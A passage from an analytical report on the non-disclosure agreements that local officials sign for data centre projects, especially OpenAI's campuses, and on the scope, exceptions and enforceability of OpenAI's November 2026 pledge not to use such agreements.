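Asking a politician who had not signed an NDA would not have helped her much. Danny McCormick, who represents part of the area in the state legislature, told Type Investigations that he did not know about the project before the announcement either. Nobody had asked him to sign an NDA, and he thought this was because they knew what he would say. Bourgeois advises communities that do not want a data centre to zone against one in advance. That requires residents to anticipate an industry that few of them had thought about until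 recently.

Menomonie, Wisconsin, had already signed an NDA and quietly opened its zoning to data centres when residents learned of a $1.6 billion proposal in July 2025. By September the mayor had put the project on hold, and in January 2026 the city council passed a new data centre ordinance that reversed the zoning change. The developer had gained a favourable rule through 17 months of secrecy, but the project still needed the city's cooperation after residents found out what the rule was for.

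Leaders of Hermantown, Minnesota, including the mayor, had been privately discussing a data centre called "Project Loon" since at least September 2024. Over the following year the city changed its land-use plans and carried out a preliminary environmental review of the site, but refused to tell neighbours what the project was. The Star Tribune found out what it was through public records. Hundreds of people then rallied against it before a council meeting in October 2025, and a residents' group joined a lawsuit.

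Hermantown had an NDA with Mortenson, the construction company developing the project. In December 2025 the city still would not name the company behind the project or say whether it knew which company that was. Annie Harala, who chairs the county board, had signed an NDA to learn more about a project that might help the local economy. She told the Star Tribune that close friends felt she had been hiding something from them, and that she would probably not sign another.

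### The record of OpenAI's projects

Officials signed NDAs for at least two of the projects planned for OpenAI. The table covers five projects and leaves out others, including the campus in Abilene, Texas, where officials may or may not have signed, so it cannot show how often officials have signed across all of OpenAI's projects.

| Project | Did officials sign an NDA? | Other party | Stage reached |
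|---|---|---|---|
| Effingham County, Georgia | Yes: the county's development authority | OpenAI | Development authority approved the deal in July 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Yes: the county manager, the local water utility and the state university | The developers BorderPlex Digital Assets and Stack Infrastructure | County approved tax incentives in September 2025 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | No, according to the city | None | Under construction |
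| Saline Township, Michigan | None has come to light | Not applicable | Under construction |
| Pike County, Ohio | None has come to light | Not applicable | OpenAI signed its lease in August 2026 |

The entries for Saline Township and Pike County are weak evidence, because in other states uncovering an NDA usually took a records request.

Effingham County is the only one of the five where OpenAI itself is known to have been the other party. A fairly large group knew about the project before the development authority voted in July 2026. Key officials, including the school superintendent, heard about the talks in February. OpenAI and Georgia Power met the governor on 6 May, and county officials visited OpenAI's Abilene campus that month. The day before the vote, officials told the Effingham Herald that a deal was ready but demanded that the paper hold the story until the day after the meeting,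 according to The Current.

OpenAI then presented the project as a model of early community engagement, as Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, told Axios that companies would win approvals only if they were "actually doing right by these communities". The next day, with protesters outside the open house, OpenAI spokesman Aaron McLear called the project "a done deal". One resident, Diane Kreinbrink, told the Herald that the meeting "would have been helpful six months ago".

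Residents had so little say partly for reasons other than the NDA. In 2016 the development authority made Broe Real Estate Group, a private company, and its partner the exclusive developers of the industrial park, and Broe can sign contracts on the authority's behalf. The land has been zoned for industry since 2006, so residents would not have had a rezoning hearing even without an NDA. But Herndon could have told them about OpenAI months earlier, and they could have lobbied his board over the tax deal.

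In Doña Ana County, the NDAs were with the developers, and OpenAI's name became public only after the vote. Nine days before the vote, commissioner Gloria Gameros told Haussamen that she did not know who the end user was. A lawyer for the water utility said that Stack might want to keep information about potential tenants secret. The commissioners approved the incentives in September 2025. The following week, OpenAI and Oracle listed a site in the county among their new data centres, KVIA reported, but did not give its exact location.

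The county had therefore agreed to tax breaks for a $165 billion project before its residents knew whose computers it would house. Micaela Lara Cadena, a state legislator from Las Cruces who opposes the project, told Michigan Public (2026) that people had known about the proposal for less than a month. They also hadn't seen all of the paperwork. The agreements came to 359 pages on the day of the vote. Haussamen (2025), in *Final Project Jupiter agreements grew exponentially*, counted 1,583 pages in the final versions, which the commission's chairman signed six weeks later.

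Arguments about secrecy became bitter at the Wisconsin and Michigan projects even without an NDA. When residents of Port Washington asked for the city's emails about the data centre, the city handed over the messages without their attachments. A judge found that this violated the state's open records law, Wisconsin Watch reported. Police arrested three people at a city council meeting about the project in December 2025.

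In Saline Township the complaint was about the legal settlement that let the project proceed after the board had voted against it. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, asked a court to let her challenge the settlement, which her lawyer said had been "negotiated and signed in secret". The township's attorney and clerk answered that the board had voted in public and that a clerical error made the session look closed, according to Planet Detroit (2025). A judge denied Haushalter's request, but she and other residents had already filed a separate complaint. By late April 2026 the developers had secured financing and major construction was under way, as Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reported.

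The US Department of Energy announced the Pike County data centre on 20 March 2026, at a groundbreaking on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant, Newsday (2026) reported. Residents therefore knew about the project five months before OpenAI signed its lease. The lack of mass opposition prompted the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Village in Southern Ohio Is Bucking the Data Center Backlash* (2026). The early announcement may have helped, as may the site, since a data centre on old industrial land doesn't take anyone's farm. OpenAI also expects the project to bring 2,500 long-term jobs.

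### Whether secrecy helps a project

Secrecy can save a developer money on land. Quartz gives the example of Walt Disney, whose company used dummy corporations in the 1960s to buy 27,443 acres in Florida at an average of $182 an acre. Once the buyer was known, land prices in the area jumped by more than 1,000%. This is good evidence for the value of shell companies, but it does not show that public officials need to sign secrecy agreements.

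It is much harder to tell whether NDAs improve a project's chances of approval, because none of the counts compares outcomes for projects with and without them. Wisconsin's seven projects allow a rough comparison as of early 2026. Of the four with NDAs, Beaver Dam's was under construction, Menomonie's was on hold, and those in Kenosha and Janesville were still proposals. Of the three without, Mount Pleasant's and Port Washington's were under construction, and the village of DeForest had dropped its project.

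If NDAs made a large difference to approval, one would expect the opposite pattern. But seven projects are far too few to settle this, and they differed in other ways. Mount Pleasant had wanted a major development since a huge Foxconn project there largely failed. In nearby Caledonia, Microsoft withdrew a proposal amid local opposition, although it had no NDA there either. Companies may also be more likely to ask for an NDA when a project is very large or they expect opposition, and such projects would attract more opposition even if everyone acted openly.

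The timing of disclosure seems to matter more than whether there was an NDA. In Effingham County, Rapides Parish and Beaver Dam, officials had made the main decisions before residents knew what was planned, and all three projects have moved ahead. The same happened in Rosemount, Minnesota, which approved a rezoning and a development plan for "Project Bigfoot" without publicly saying that it was a data centre. Meta later turned out to be behind it. Truthout's *Amid the Winter Storm, a Rural SC County Quietly Approved a $2.4B* reports that the council in Marion County, South Carolina, signed an NDA and approved a $2.4 billion data centre in January 2026, as a winter storm approached and most residents did not know about the meeting.

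Projects that still needed decisions from local politicians when the news came out did worse. The Menomonie project stalled. DeForest dropped its $12 billion proposal the day after Wisconsin Watch reported on months of private talks, though the state had also advised that the village's plan to annex the land was against the public interest. Garofalo's complaint that NDAs let the public in "after they're no longer allowed to participate" fits these cases well.

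A developer that keeps a project secret until the vote still faces risks after approval. OpenAI got a unanimous vote in Effingham County, but within weeks opponents were searching public records for grounds to challenge the project, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026). Raphael Warnock, a US senator from Georgia, visited the county and called for a statewide moratorium on data centre construction, with exceptions for projects that meet certain safeguards. He described the lack of transparency there as "unacceptable", according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. A moratorium would also hurt companies that had been more open, so one developer's secrecy can harm the rest of the industry.

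Officials often sign because they fear losing the project, but the developer CloudHQ kept talking to Chaska, Minnesota, after the city declined its NDA. Chaska believes such agreements conflict with the state's records laws. CloudHQ now has preliminary approval for a data centre of 1.5 million square feet in the city. Monroe County, Georgia, also turned down an NDA, in its case from Google, which had already bought land there, as 41NBC's *Google's NDA request in Monroe County sparks privacy concerns* reported.

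Officials who refused to sign have sometimes learned about a project later as a result. Craig High, a supervisor in Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, would not sign an NDA that Talen Energy required before a meeting, so the meeting never happened. He found out months later that Talen wanted to build a data centre. But Talen still needed the county to rezone the land, and county officials have repeatedly voted against doing so.

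In Osage County, Oklahoma, commissioner Steve Talburt refused to sign NDAs despite pressure from Google, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. Google later cut the county out of a tax agreement. Talburt said this happened after the commissioners pushed back on Google's proposed payment, so the dispute over money may have mattered more than his refusal to sign. Google could also turn to the city of Sand Springs, which had annexed the land and was willing to negotiate. A county without a rival for the site would have been in a stronger position.

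Some people on the industry's side think NDAs are not worth the trouble. Blake Nixon, chief executive of Geronimo Power, which has proposed a large data centre in south-west Minnesota, told the Star Tribune that his company does not ask local governments to sign them. He had seen how badly people reacted when wind-farm companies insisted on NDAs. Frank Hoegen, a Pennsylvania lawyer whose clients include data centre developers, told Turner that he would never encourage a developer to ask a municipality for one.

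## What OpenAI pledged on 5 November 2026

OpenAI had insisted on non-disclosure agreements in Effingham County while it was choosing a site. On 5 November it promised that it "will not use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with public officials", in a list of commitments reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026). The promise allows "narrow protections" for legitimate security information, trade secrets, and proprietary or competitively sensitive information, so its effect depends heavily on how broadly OpenAI interprets those exceptions. The promise is a small part of the National Community Compact, which also covers energy costs, water, electricity use, noise and jobs.

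### "Will not use" or "will not require"

News reports disagree about what OpenAI pledged. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it pledged not to use NDAs. Fortune's *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026) reports a weaker promise not to require officials to sign NDAs "as a condition of discussions or negotiations". EconoTimes' *Ballotpedia Says 46 of 47 Data Center Measures Favor Limits* (2026) also uses the words "not require" but omits the phrase about discussions.

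The most likely explanation is that OpenAI worded the promise differently in its announcement and in the compact itself. The announcement has "will not use", but Sataua was summarising the compact. If the compact has the weaker wording, OpenAI could cite it in a dispute as the fuller statement of its commitments. A town would be wise to assume the weaker version applies until OpenAI clarifies the matter.

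The difference matters most when OpenAI asks for an NDA without insisting on one. A promise not to require NDAs would still allow this, but a promise not to use them would rule it out, apart from the exceptions. Many officials would probably sign even if signing were optional, because they would worry that a rival town had already signed or that the company would tell them less if they refused.

The two versions also differ on NDAs that come from someone else. In Louisiana, the state's economic development agency had officials sign them. OpenAI could join a project there and truthfully say that it had not required any NDAs. It would be harder for OpenAI to say that it did not use them, since it would be benefiting from them.

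A promise about conditions for "discussions or negotiations" might not cover a secrecy clause in the final contract. Such clauses can matter a great deal. In western Virginia, the water authority's NDA with Google continued after the project became public. If OpenAI does not use NDAs at all, it could include such a clause only for information covered by the exceptions.

Either version would have ruled out the broad NDAs in Effingham County, because OpenAI required them. But neither would have obliged officials to tell residents anything, and Commissioner Roger Burdette kept quiet without signing an NDA. Whether residents hear about the next project in time therefore depends heavily on what OpenAI itself discloses, and when.

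### What OpenAI will publish, and when

OpenAI promised to involve residents "early enough to ensure their input shapes project plans". This commitment comes closest to early notice, but it sets no date and does not mention any particular vote. In Effingham County, smaller matters such as noise protection stayed open for months after the vote on the tax deal. A company could consult residents only about such matters and still say that their input had shaped the plans. The day after the tax vote, OpenAI presented Effingham as a model of early engagement, which is a reason for caution about what it means by "early".

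Each campus will also have a local compact that adapts the national commitments to the site and adds local priorities. The other disclosures are more specific. The table compares the deadlines in OpenAI's list of commitments with those in press accounts.

| What OpenAI promises | Deadline in OpenAI's list | Deadline in press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Construction plans | Before operations begin | Before construction begins (Deutscher) |
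| Independent noise studies | Before operations begin, then every year | Same (EconoTimes); "noise projections" before construction begins (Deutscher) |
| Water and electricity use at each site | None | None |
| Number of jobs expected | None | None |
| Progress reports | Every year | Every year once construction is under way (Deutscher) |
| A local contact for residents | For the life of the campus | Once construction is under way (Deutscher) |
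| Local compact | None | None |

The disagreement about when OpenAI will publish construction plans probably comes from a clumsy sentence. OpenAI gave the plans and the noise studies the same deadline, "before operations begin and annually afterward". That deadline suits noise studies, but construction plans are of no use to the neighbours once the building is finished, so OpenAI may well intend to publish them before construction, as Deutscher reported.

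The noise projections may be part of the construction plans, which will address traffic, noise and lighting, according to EconoTimes. If so, OpenAI could publish a noise forecast before building starts and an independent study before the computers are switched on. But OpenAI's own wording commits it only to the later deadline.

Even the earlier deadline may be too late to influence a vote. In Effingham County, the development authority approved the deal in July 2026. OpenAI wants to start building in early 2027 and does not expect power before 2028. On that schedule, OpenAI could meet both deadlines by publishing its construction plans about half a year after the vote and its first noise study a year after that. Residents could then use the documents to press for changes to the site or to complain about a breach of the county's noise rules, but it would be too late to use them to decide whether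 they wanted the campus.

The promise on water and electricity has a similar weakness. OpenAI will publish each site's "use", which most naturally means metered consumption, and that can't be measured until the campus is running. A judge in Roanoke, Virginia, has called this kind of disclosure "useless" to the public because it comes after the deal. OpenAI also promised to develop a water plan for every campus, with a preference for closed-loop or other low-water cooling. A plan could show residents the figure they need before the vote, which is the most water the campus might take in a day. But the list commits OpenAI only to developing the plan and does not mention publishing it.

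Figures for each site would still be useful, because a town cannot judge the effect on its own aquifer or power lines from a company-wide total. Residents could also use site figures to check the forecasts that officials relied on. In Effingham County, for instance, they could compare the metered water use with the projection in the state filing.

OpenAI also promised to publish the number of jobs it expects to create, work with unions and training providers to prepare residents for them, and report every year on hiring and apprenticeships. For Pike County, Ohio, it has forecast 26,000 construction jobs and 2,500 long-term jobs with an average salary of $80,000, according to EconoTimes. An annual count would show how many of the long-term jobs are filled. It would be more useful if it also showed how many went to local people, which OpenAI did not explicitly promise in the national list.

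On energy, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its electricity and of the infrastructure needed to supply it. It also promised to provide financial assurances before major spending begins, so that other customers do not have to pay for power lines and plants if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project. Three days earlier, it had promised to cut electricity use at the US campuses it develops directly when extreme weather or other emergencies strain the grid (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). Residents may have trouble checking whether OpenAI is paying its full share, because that depends on its contract with the utility, and in Georgia the terms of that contract are secret.

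### The promises that came before

Much of the compact has precedents in earlier OpenAI commitments. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026), published in January 2026, a year after the company announced its Stargate building programme, set out commitments to the towns that host its campuses. Every site was to have its own plan, based on residents' concerns and local conditions, which is recognisably the same idea as the local compacts.

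OpenAI's main promise in January was that the campuses would not raise local electricity prices. OpenAI said the method would vary by location, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). In Wisconsin, its partners Oracle and Vantage were working with the utility on new solar power and batteries, under a special rate meant to protect existing customers. In Michigan, its partners were paying for battery storage.

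OpenAI evidently thought it could commit to listening to a community while keeping its project secret from residents. When it made these promises, it had been in contact with Effingham County's development authority for nearly three months. Residents there had no chance to shape a community plan until July, because they did not know OpenAI was coming.

The Georgia announcement in July included more promises on power and water, as well as the $80 million in community grants. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI has set aside $4.8 million of that for free meals for the county's 14,000 schoolchildren. The meals are a benefit, but residents had no say in the deal that produced the grants.

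On 7 August, 17 days after the Effingham vote, OpenAI wrote to Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had set out standards for data centres in his state. In the letter, Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute (the computing power that AI runs on), promised that the company would keep project costs off the bills of households and small businesses, support new power generation, use little water and listen to communities early. OpenAI (2026) published the letter three days later.

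In a paragraph of the letter about transparency, OpenAI promised to give the state and local communities "accurate and timely information" about electricity and water use, infrastructure investments, public incentives and protections for the community. The letter does not mention NDAs or make clear what "timely" means, so OpenAI could have kept this promise while asking officials to stay silent until a vote. The letter goes further than the November list in one respect, because the list has no equivalent promise to disclose public incentives. The policy blueprint that OpenAI released with the compact instead asks lawmakers to make tax incentive agreements public. It also calls for legal limits on NDAs.

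OpenAI used the word "compact" later in August, when it announced its lease in Pike County. It promised to meet residents, officials, schools, businesses and unions to work out an "Ohio Community Compact", which would turn its general principles into specific, public measures. It also promised to report yearly on local hiring, community investment, water and energy. The company says it has committed $40 million to community priorities there. It and SB Energy, the project's developer, have committed $6 million to childcare, which local families had called a priority.

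By the end of August, OpenAI had already promised to pay for its power, save water, report every year and negotiate a compact with at least one community. The NDA promise is harder to trace back that far, even though the transparency paragraph in the Texas letter would have been an obvious place for it.

### The votes of 3 November

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections, classed 28 of them as limiting development and 13 as making it easier. Voters backed the limits or rejected the pro-development measures in all but one case. The six earlier votes in 2026 also went against development, bringing the total to 46 out of 47.

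These results do not measure national opinion, because data centres are most likely to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over them. Some of the measures were also advisory and did not change any law. Still, opponents won almost all the votes, including those on whether to help developers. Gallup's national poll in March suggests that opposition extends beyond these places.

The elections for higher office affected OpenAI more directly. Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to pause data centre permits, won the governorship of Texas. She will succeed Abbott, so OpenAI's August assurances to him will soon have to satisfy a much more sceptical governor.

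Democrats also took control of the US Senate. They won the seats contested in the two states where OpenAI had announced its largest campuses that summer, according to ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026). In Georgia, Jon Ossoff won re-election with 59% of the vote. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, by about five points. Data centres were only one issue in these races, and a senator cannot veto a local tax deal. But OpenAI had good reason to pay attention to the results, because it would need permits, electricity and political goodwill for years.

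### A plan already in progress, or an answer to the vote

OpenAI says it was working on the new commitments before the election, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*. Most coverage connected them with the election result. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, presented the pledge as one of the extra concessions companies would now have to make to keep building.

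Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the same connection in a LinkedIn post on the day of the announcement. He wrote that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action". He acknowledged that data centres had come to stand for wider worries about the cost of living, corporate power and communities losing control over their future.

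Both accounts can be true. The August promises in Ohio support OpenAI's version, since they already included a compact and yearly reports. So does the Grid Protectors Program, a promise to cut power use in emergencies, which OpenAI's *Global Affairs* page lists under 2 November, the day before the vote. A company would also struggle to write a national compact and a set of legislative proposals in two days. The election probably influenced when OpenAI published the documents and how it presented them more than what they said.

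This leaves open when OpenAI decided to give up NDAs. It could have added the pledge late, once the election results were in. But apart from the election, OpenAI had faced protests, lawsuits and a senator's criticism since July over the secrecy in Effingham County, and those alone might have persuaded it that NDAs were causing more trouble than they saved. Only drafts or internal messages could settle the question, and OpenAI has not published any.

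### From data centres to "compute campuses"

In the documents, OpenAI also calls its large data centres "compute campuses", a new name that was already in the news on 2 November. The company argues in the policy blueprint that the name reflects an economic role beyond the buildings, because specialised equipment and repeated hardware upgrades create steady work for skilled workers and local suppliers. A spokesperson told Sataua that the aim was lasting local jobs and economic development, with communities having a say in how the campuses are built.

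Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, doubts the name will help. "You can’t rename your way out of a problem," he told Sataua. He compared it to Facebook renaming itself Meta. He thought the company was partly trying to escape public anger about social media, but it remained a social media company. In his view, a new name works best after the product has improved, when people have a reason to look again. He also thinks "campus" promises too much. People associate the word with a university, or at least with a place where researchers work, and these sites mostly contain servers and power equipment.

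Adamson is right that OpenAI introduced the name before it had built any campuses under the compact, so residents have only the promises to go by. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, expects the term to confuse people at first without changing their minds. Once they understood what it meant, he said, they would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses a lot of water and raises their energy costs.

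## Which projects the pledge covers, what may stay secret and who can enforce it

The National Community Compact applies to future US campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). Until now OpenAI has mostly used other companies' buildings, so the promise on NDAs does not cover most of its best-known sites.

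### Who owns the campuses

| Site | Developer | Owner | Operator | Stage | Covered by the compact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Crusoe and its investors | Oracle runs the computers | In use by January 2026 | No |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Related Digital and its investors | Oracle will run the computers | Under construction by April 2026 | No |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage Data Centers | Vantage | Oracle will run the computers | Under construction by early 2026 | No |
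| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI | OpenAI bought the land; financing unsettled | Undecided | Announced in July 2026 | Unclear |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | SB Energy | SB Energy | OpenAI signed its lease in August 2026 | No |

OpenAI is the end user at Abilene, Saline Township and Port Washington, but Oracle rents the buildings from their developers and supplies the computing power. All three projects also began before the pledge, so they would probably fall outside it even if OpenAI bought them.

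OpenAI's January promises were broader and covered its Stargate campuses in general, among which it counted sites in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. People in Saline Township can therefore hold OpenAI to what it said in January about electricity prices, but not to what it said in November about NDAs.

Pike County is the most important exclusion because it is by far the largest of the five. OpenAI has made some separate promises there, including one in August to publish the project's expected water use once the site design was final, which is more than it promised nationally. But it said nothing there about NDAs.

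OpenAI may well lease again, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In Ohio it pays only as finished capacity becomes available, and Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and backing some of SB Energy's borrowing. If OpenAI repeats that arrangement elsewhere, it could add a lot of capacity that the compact doesn't cover.

Of the five sites, only Effingham County might qualify. It is the first data centre where OpenAI is leading the design and development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (2026). In Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, described it as the first project where "we're going in at the ground level".

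Whether the Georgia campus counts as a "future" campus is debatable. OpenAI announced it in July but does not plan to start building until 2027. The November announcement used the campus as an example of flexible power use, because Georgia Power can cut its supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. EconoTimes, however, described the Georgia promises as an earlier step that the new commitments extend.

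Ownership is uncertain too. The Current GA (2026) reported that in July a state form listed the developer as "Octans GA LLC c/o Butler Snow" and the site still belonged to the county's development authority. OpenAI has since bought the land. But development authorities in Georgia often provide a tax break by holding the title to a property and leasing it to the company. If Effingham's deal works that way, OpenAI might not be the legal owner of its own campus until the tax break ends. It would be odd for OpenAI to rely on this technicality, and the company could settle the matter by saying that Effingham is covered.

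The bigger problem with "owns and operates" is that officials sign NDAs at the start of a site search, when the ownership of the campus may be undecided. OpenAI first met Effingham's development authority in October 2025 and was still working on the financing and the operating model almost nine months later. If it approached another county in the same way, nobody at the first meeting could say whether the compact applied. A promise covering every site where OpenAI negotiates, whoever ends up owning the building, would avoid this problem.

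### NDAs that someone else requests

Even at a campus that the pledge clearly covers, OpenAI is rarely the only company talking to officials. The pledge applies to OpenAI's own agreements, so several other companies could still ask officials to sign secrecy agreements.

A development partner could do so most easily, as BorderPlex and Stack did in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and this could happen again without OpenAI breaking its word. OpenAI could prevent it by writing the promise into its contracts with partners, as large companies often do with labour or safety rules, but its list of commitments does not include this. The policy blueprint does ask lawmakers for similar limits across the industry, which would cover partners if states adopted them.

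A land agent might also want secrecy while it collects options on land. This usually concerns private sellers, but in Effingham County the public and private roles overlap. Broe, the industrial park's private developer, markets the development authority's land and can sign contracts on the authority's behalf. An NDA between OpenAI and Broe would bind the firm that markets public land to secrecy, but OpenAI could argue that the contract was between two private companies and that no public official had signed anything.

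The pledge also leaves a gap for utilities. Georgia Power is investor-owned, so its staff are not public officials, and OpenAI can presumably still sign NDAs with it. A city-owned utility is different because its managers work for the public. Either kind of utility could ask county officials to keep its plans secret, including the routes of new power lines.

The pledge should cover OpenAI's affiliates. It would mean little if OpenAI's subsidiary Octans GA LLC could sign the NDAs that OpenAI had given up, and most people would regard that as a breach. But OpenAI did not promise to stop using shell companies or code names, so an official who is free to talk may still know only that "Octans" is interested in some land.

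Agreements officials have already signed seem to remain in force. OpenAI's pledge lists what it "will not" do and includes no offer to release anyone from an existing NDA. Brandt Herndon's restrictions in Effingham County ended in July, but NDAs of this kind can last for years after talks end. The company an NDA protects can easily release officials by waiving it in a letter. OpenAI could do this for its own agreements, but not for those that belong to BorderPlex or Stack.

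### How wide the exceptions are

OpenAI may still ask for confidentiality to protect legitimate security information, trade secrets, and proprietary or competitively sensitive information. Security information is fairly easy to recognise, and the word "legitimate" gives officials some grounds to question a doubtful claim. Trade secrets have a legal definition, and the company would have to show that the information meets it.

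"Competitively sensitive" is a much wider term than "proprietary". The pledge does not define it, and almost any fact about a large project might help a competitor a little. Because the exception joins the two terms with "or", information can qualify without being proprietary.

In a dispute over its water use in Virginia, Google argued that competitors could learn from an estimate of that use. It lost because it did not own the estimate. If OpenAI made the same claim about a water forecast, the argument would fit the wording of the pledge's exception for competitively sensitive information, whoever owned the forecast.

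OpenAI called the protections "narrow", which is a good reason to reject the broadest readings. The pledge would have almost no effect if the exception covered a campus's size, water use and tax terms.

OpenAI first decides whether an exception applies, since it chooses what to ask officials to keep secret. The officials can refuse or negotiate, but they may worry about losing the project. No independent person reviews OpenAI's decision at that point. If a resident later makes a records request, the agency must apply state law, and an attorney general or judge may review its decision under that law, not OpenAI's pledge. A resident might therefore obtain a document that an NDA covered, but would first have to work out what to ask for.

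### An invented example: a one-gigawatt campus

Suppose OpenAI wants to build a one-gigawatt campus in the fictional Alder County. It contacts the county's development agency in February 2027 and buys options on the land in April. The county votes on the rezoning and the tax deal in September. Construction starts in March 2028, and the campus opens in September 2029. OpenAI will own and operate it, so the compact applies.

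In February, OpenAI sends the agency a short NDA that covers only the permitted exceptions. The table shows what it might try to include.

| Information | Could an exception cover it? | Must OpenAI publish it under its list of commitments? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's name | Possibly, as competitively sensitive, until the announcement | Not explicitly, but a local compact would reveal it | No date |
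| Site | Possibly, while OpenAI is buying land | Yes, in effect, through the construction plans | Before opening, or before construction in one press account |
| Power demand | Arguably, as competitively sensitive | Actual use only | After opening |
| Water use | Arguably, as competitively sensitive | Actual use only; OpenAI must prepare a water plan but did not promise to publish it | After opening |
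| Tax terms | Only on a very broad reading | No | Not applicable |
| Backup generators | Their controls and weak points, as security information; hardly their number or noise | Partly, through construction plans and noise studies | Before opening |
| Land price | Yes, until the purchase | No | Not applicable |
| Chip supplier | Yes, as competitively sensitive | No | Not applicable |
| Security layout | Yes | No | Not applicable |
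| Start date | Possibly, as competitively sensitive | Not explicitly, though construction plans may show it | No date |

Secrecy is easy to justify for the land price and the security layout. OpenAI has an obvious reason to withhold the price until April, and the county's residents do not need a map of the cameras at all. The chip supplier matters far more to competitors and investors than to neighbours, but OpenAI has sometimes announced it anyway, as with the Pike County campus, which will use only Nvidia's AI equipment.

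Whether power demand may stay secret is harder to decide. If each AI chip in Alder County needs two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a competitor who knew that the campus would draw one gigawatt could estimate that it would hold about 500,000 chips. That would be useful to the competitor, but OpenAI itself announced the equivalent figures for Georgia and Ohio. It would have trouble arguing in August that the total is too sensitive to reveal when it plans to announce the same number in September.

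If the county's water system has 500,000 gallons a day to spare and the campus could need 300,000 on its busiest day, approving the campus would leave 200,000 gallons for new homes and other businesses. Residents would want to know this before the vote in September 2027. Under OpenAI's promise to publish the site's water use, they would not have a full year of measurements until September 2030, three years after the vote.

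The tax terms are different because they describe what the public is giving up. OpenAI's blueprint asks lawmakers to make the terms of government tax incentives public, so it would be awkward for the company to insist on hiding them here, though it might say that its offer is competitively sensitive while other counties are still bidding. The compact would not require OpenAI to publish the terms before the vote, even if nobody in Alder County signed an NDA about them.

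Under the broadest reading of the exceptions, officials in Alder County could keep the name, size, water forecast and start date secret until just before September, which would be close to what happened in Effingham County. Under a narrow reading, they would keep the land price secret for two months and the security layout secret permanently, but could discuss the rest from February.

Alder County could improve its position by asking for a list of specific confidential items, each with a reason and an expiry date, and refusing to sign a general description. It could then publish the list, so that residents could at least dispute an entry such as "water forecast, competitively sensitive, until 2029" before the vote.

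### Making the promise binding

A company's public promise is not normally a contract. A contract needs another party who accepts the terms and gives something in return, and nobody signed the National Community Compact with OpenAI. Even without a contract, US courts sometimes enforce a promise if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A county that turned away another company because OpenAI had promised openness might try this argument. An ordinary resident would find it much harder to show such a loss.

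OpenAI argued in November that voluntary commitments by companies need support from federal, state and local rules, EconoTimes reported.

The local compacts could be the simplest solution, depending on how OpenAI writes them. In Effingham County, it promised a Georgia Community Compact that would "memorialize" its commitments and set out "clear accountability measures". If the county and OpenAI both sign a compact that sets out duties and penalties, it may well be an enforceable contract. If OpenAI only publishes it after consulting residents, it will be another public promise with more local detail. Even a signed compact might allow only the county to sue, unless it clearly gave residents the right to enforce it themselves.

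A development agreement is a more conventional contract, in which a developer and a local government settle matters such as roads, water connections and the phases of construction. The government could add a promise by the developer to publish water forecasts or disclose every NDA connected with the project, and could sue if the developer broke it.

Permit conditions have stronger penalties. If a county makes an annual noise study a condition of its approval, it can usually fine a developer who fails to provide one, and may be able to stop work on the site. Such conditions generally have to concern the development's effects on its surroundings. A county could easily justify one about noise or water, but a developer might challenge one about what officials may say.

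The county could also demand repayment of tax incentives. OpenAI's discount in Effingham County is half the normal property tax, so it is worth about as much as the $870 million the company is expected to pay, or $58 million a year on average. A clause cancelling one year's discount for a serious breach would deter the company much more than bad publicity would.

Tax deals more often depend on investment and jobs. The development authority's 26-page memorandum with Octans GA LLC includes commitments on both, according to The Current, and the Effingham campus must start with at least 400 permanent jobs. In its blueprint, OpenAI supports such measurable commitments and letting governments recover benefits when developers fall short. Developers can more easily revise a forecast that carries no penalty. In August, OpenAI expected 35,000 construction jobs in Pike County, but by November the published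 figure was 26,000. The two figures may count jobs differently, but a contract would have needed to specify which count applied.

All these methods come too late to block an NDA, which officials sign at the first meeting, months before the compact, development agreement, permit and tax deal. By the time a county has a contract it can enforce, the secrecy may already have served its purpose. A later contract could still penalise an undisclosed NDA, which would give OpenAI a reason to be careful from the start. To prevent NDAs altogether, the county needs its own rule before the company arrives, such as a policy that officials will not sign them.

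### After a breach

A resident would first have to find out that an NDA existed. An official who had promised not to reveal the talks could hardly report the NDA, so the breach might stay hidden until the project was public. The resident could then request the NDA, which is usually a public record, and compare it with the pledge's exceptions. An agreement covering "all non-public information" would clearly break the promise, but one covering "competitively sensitive information" might repeat OpenAI's own phrase and still keep everything important secret.

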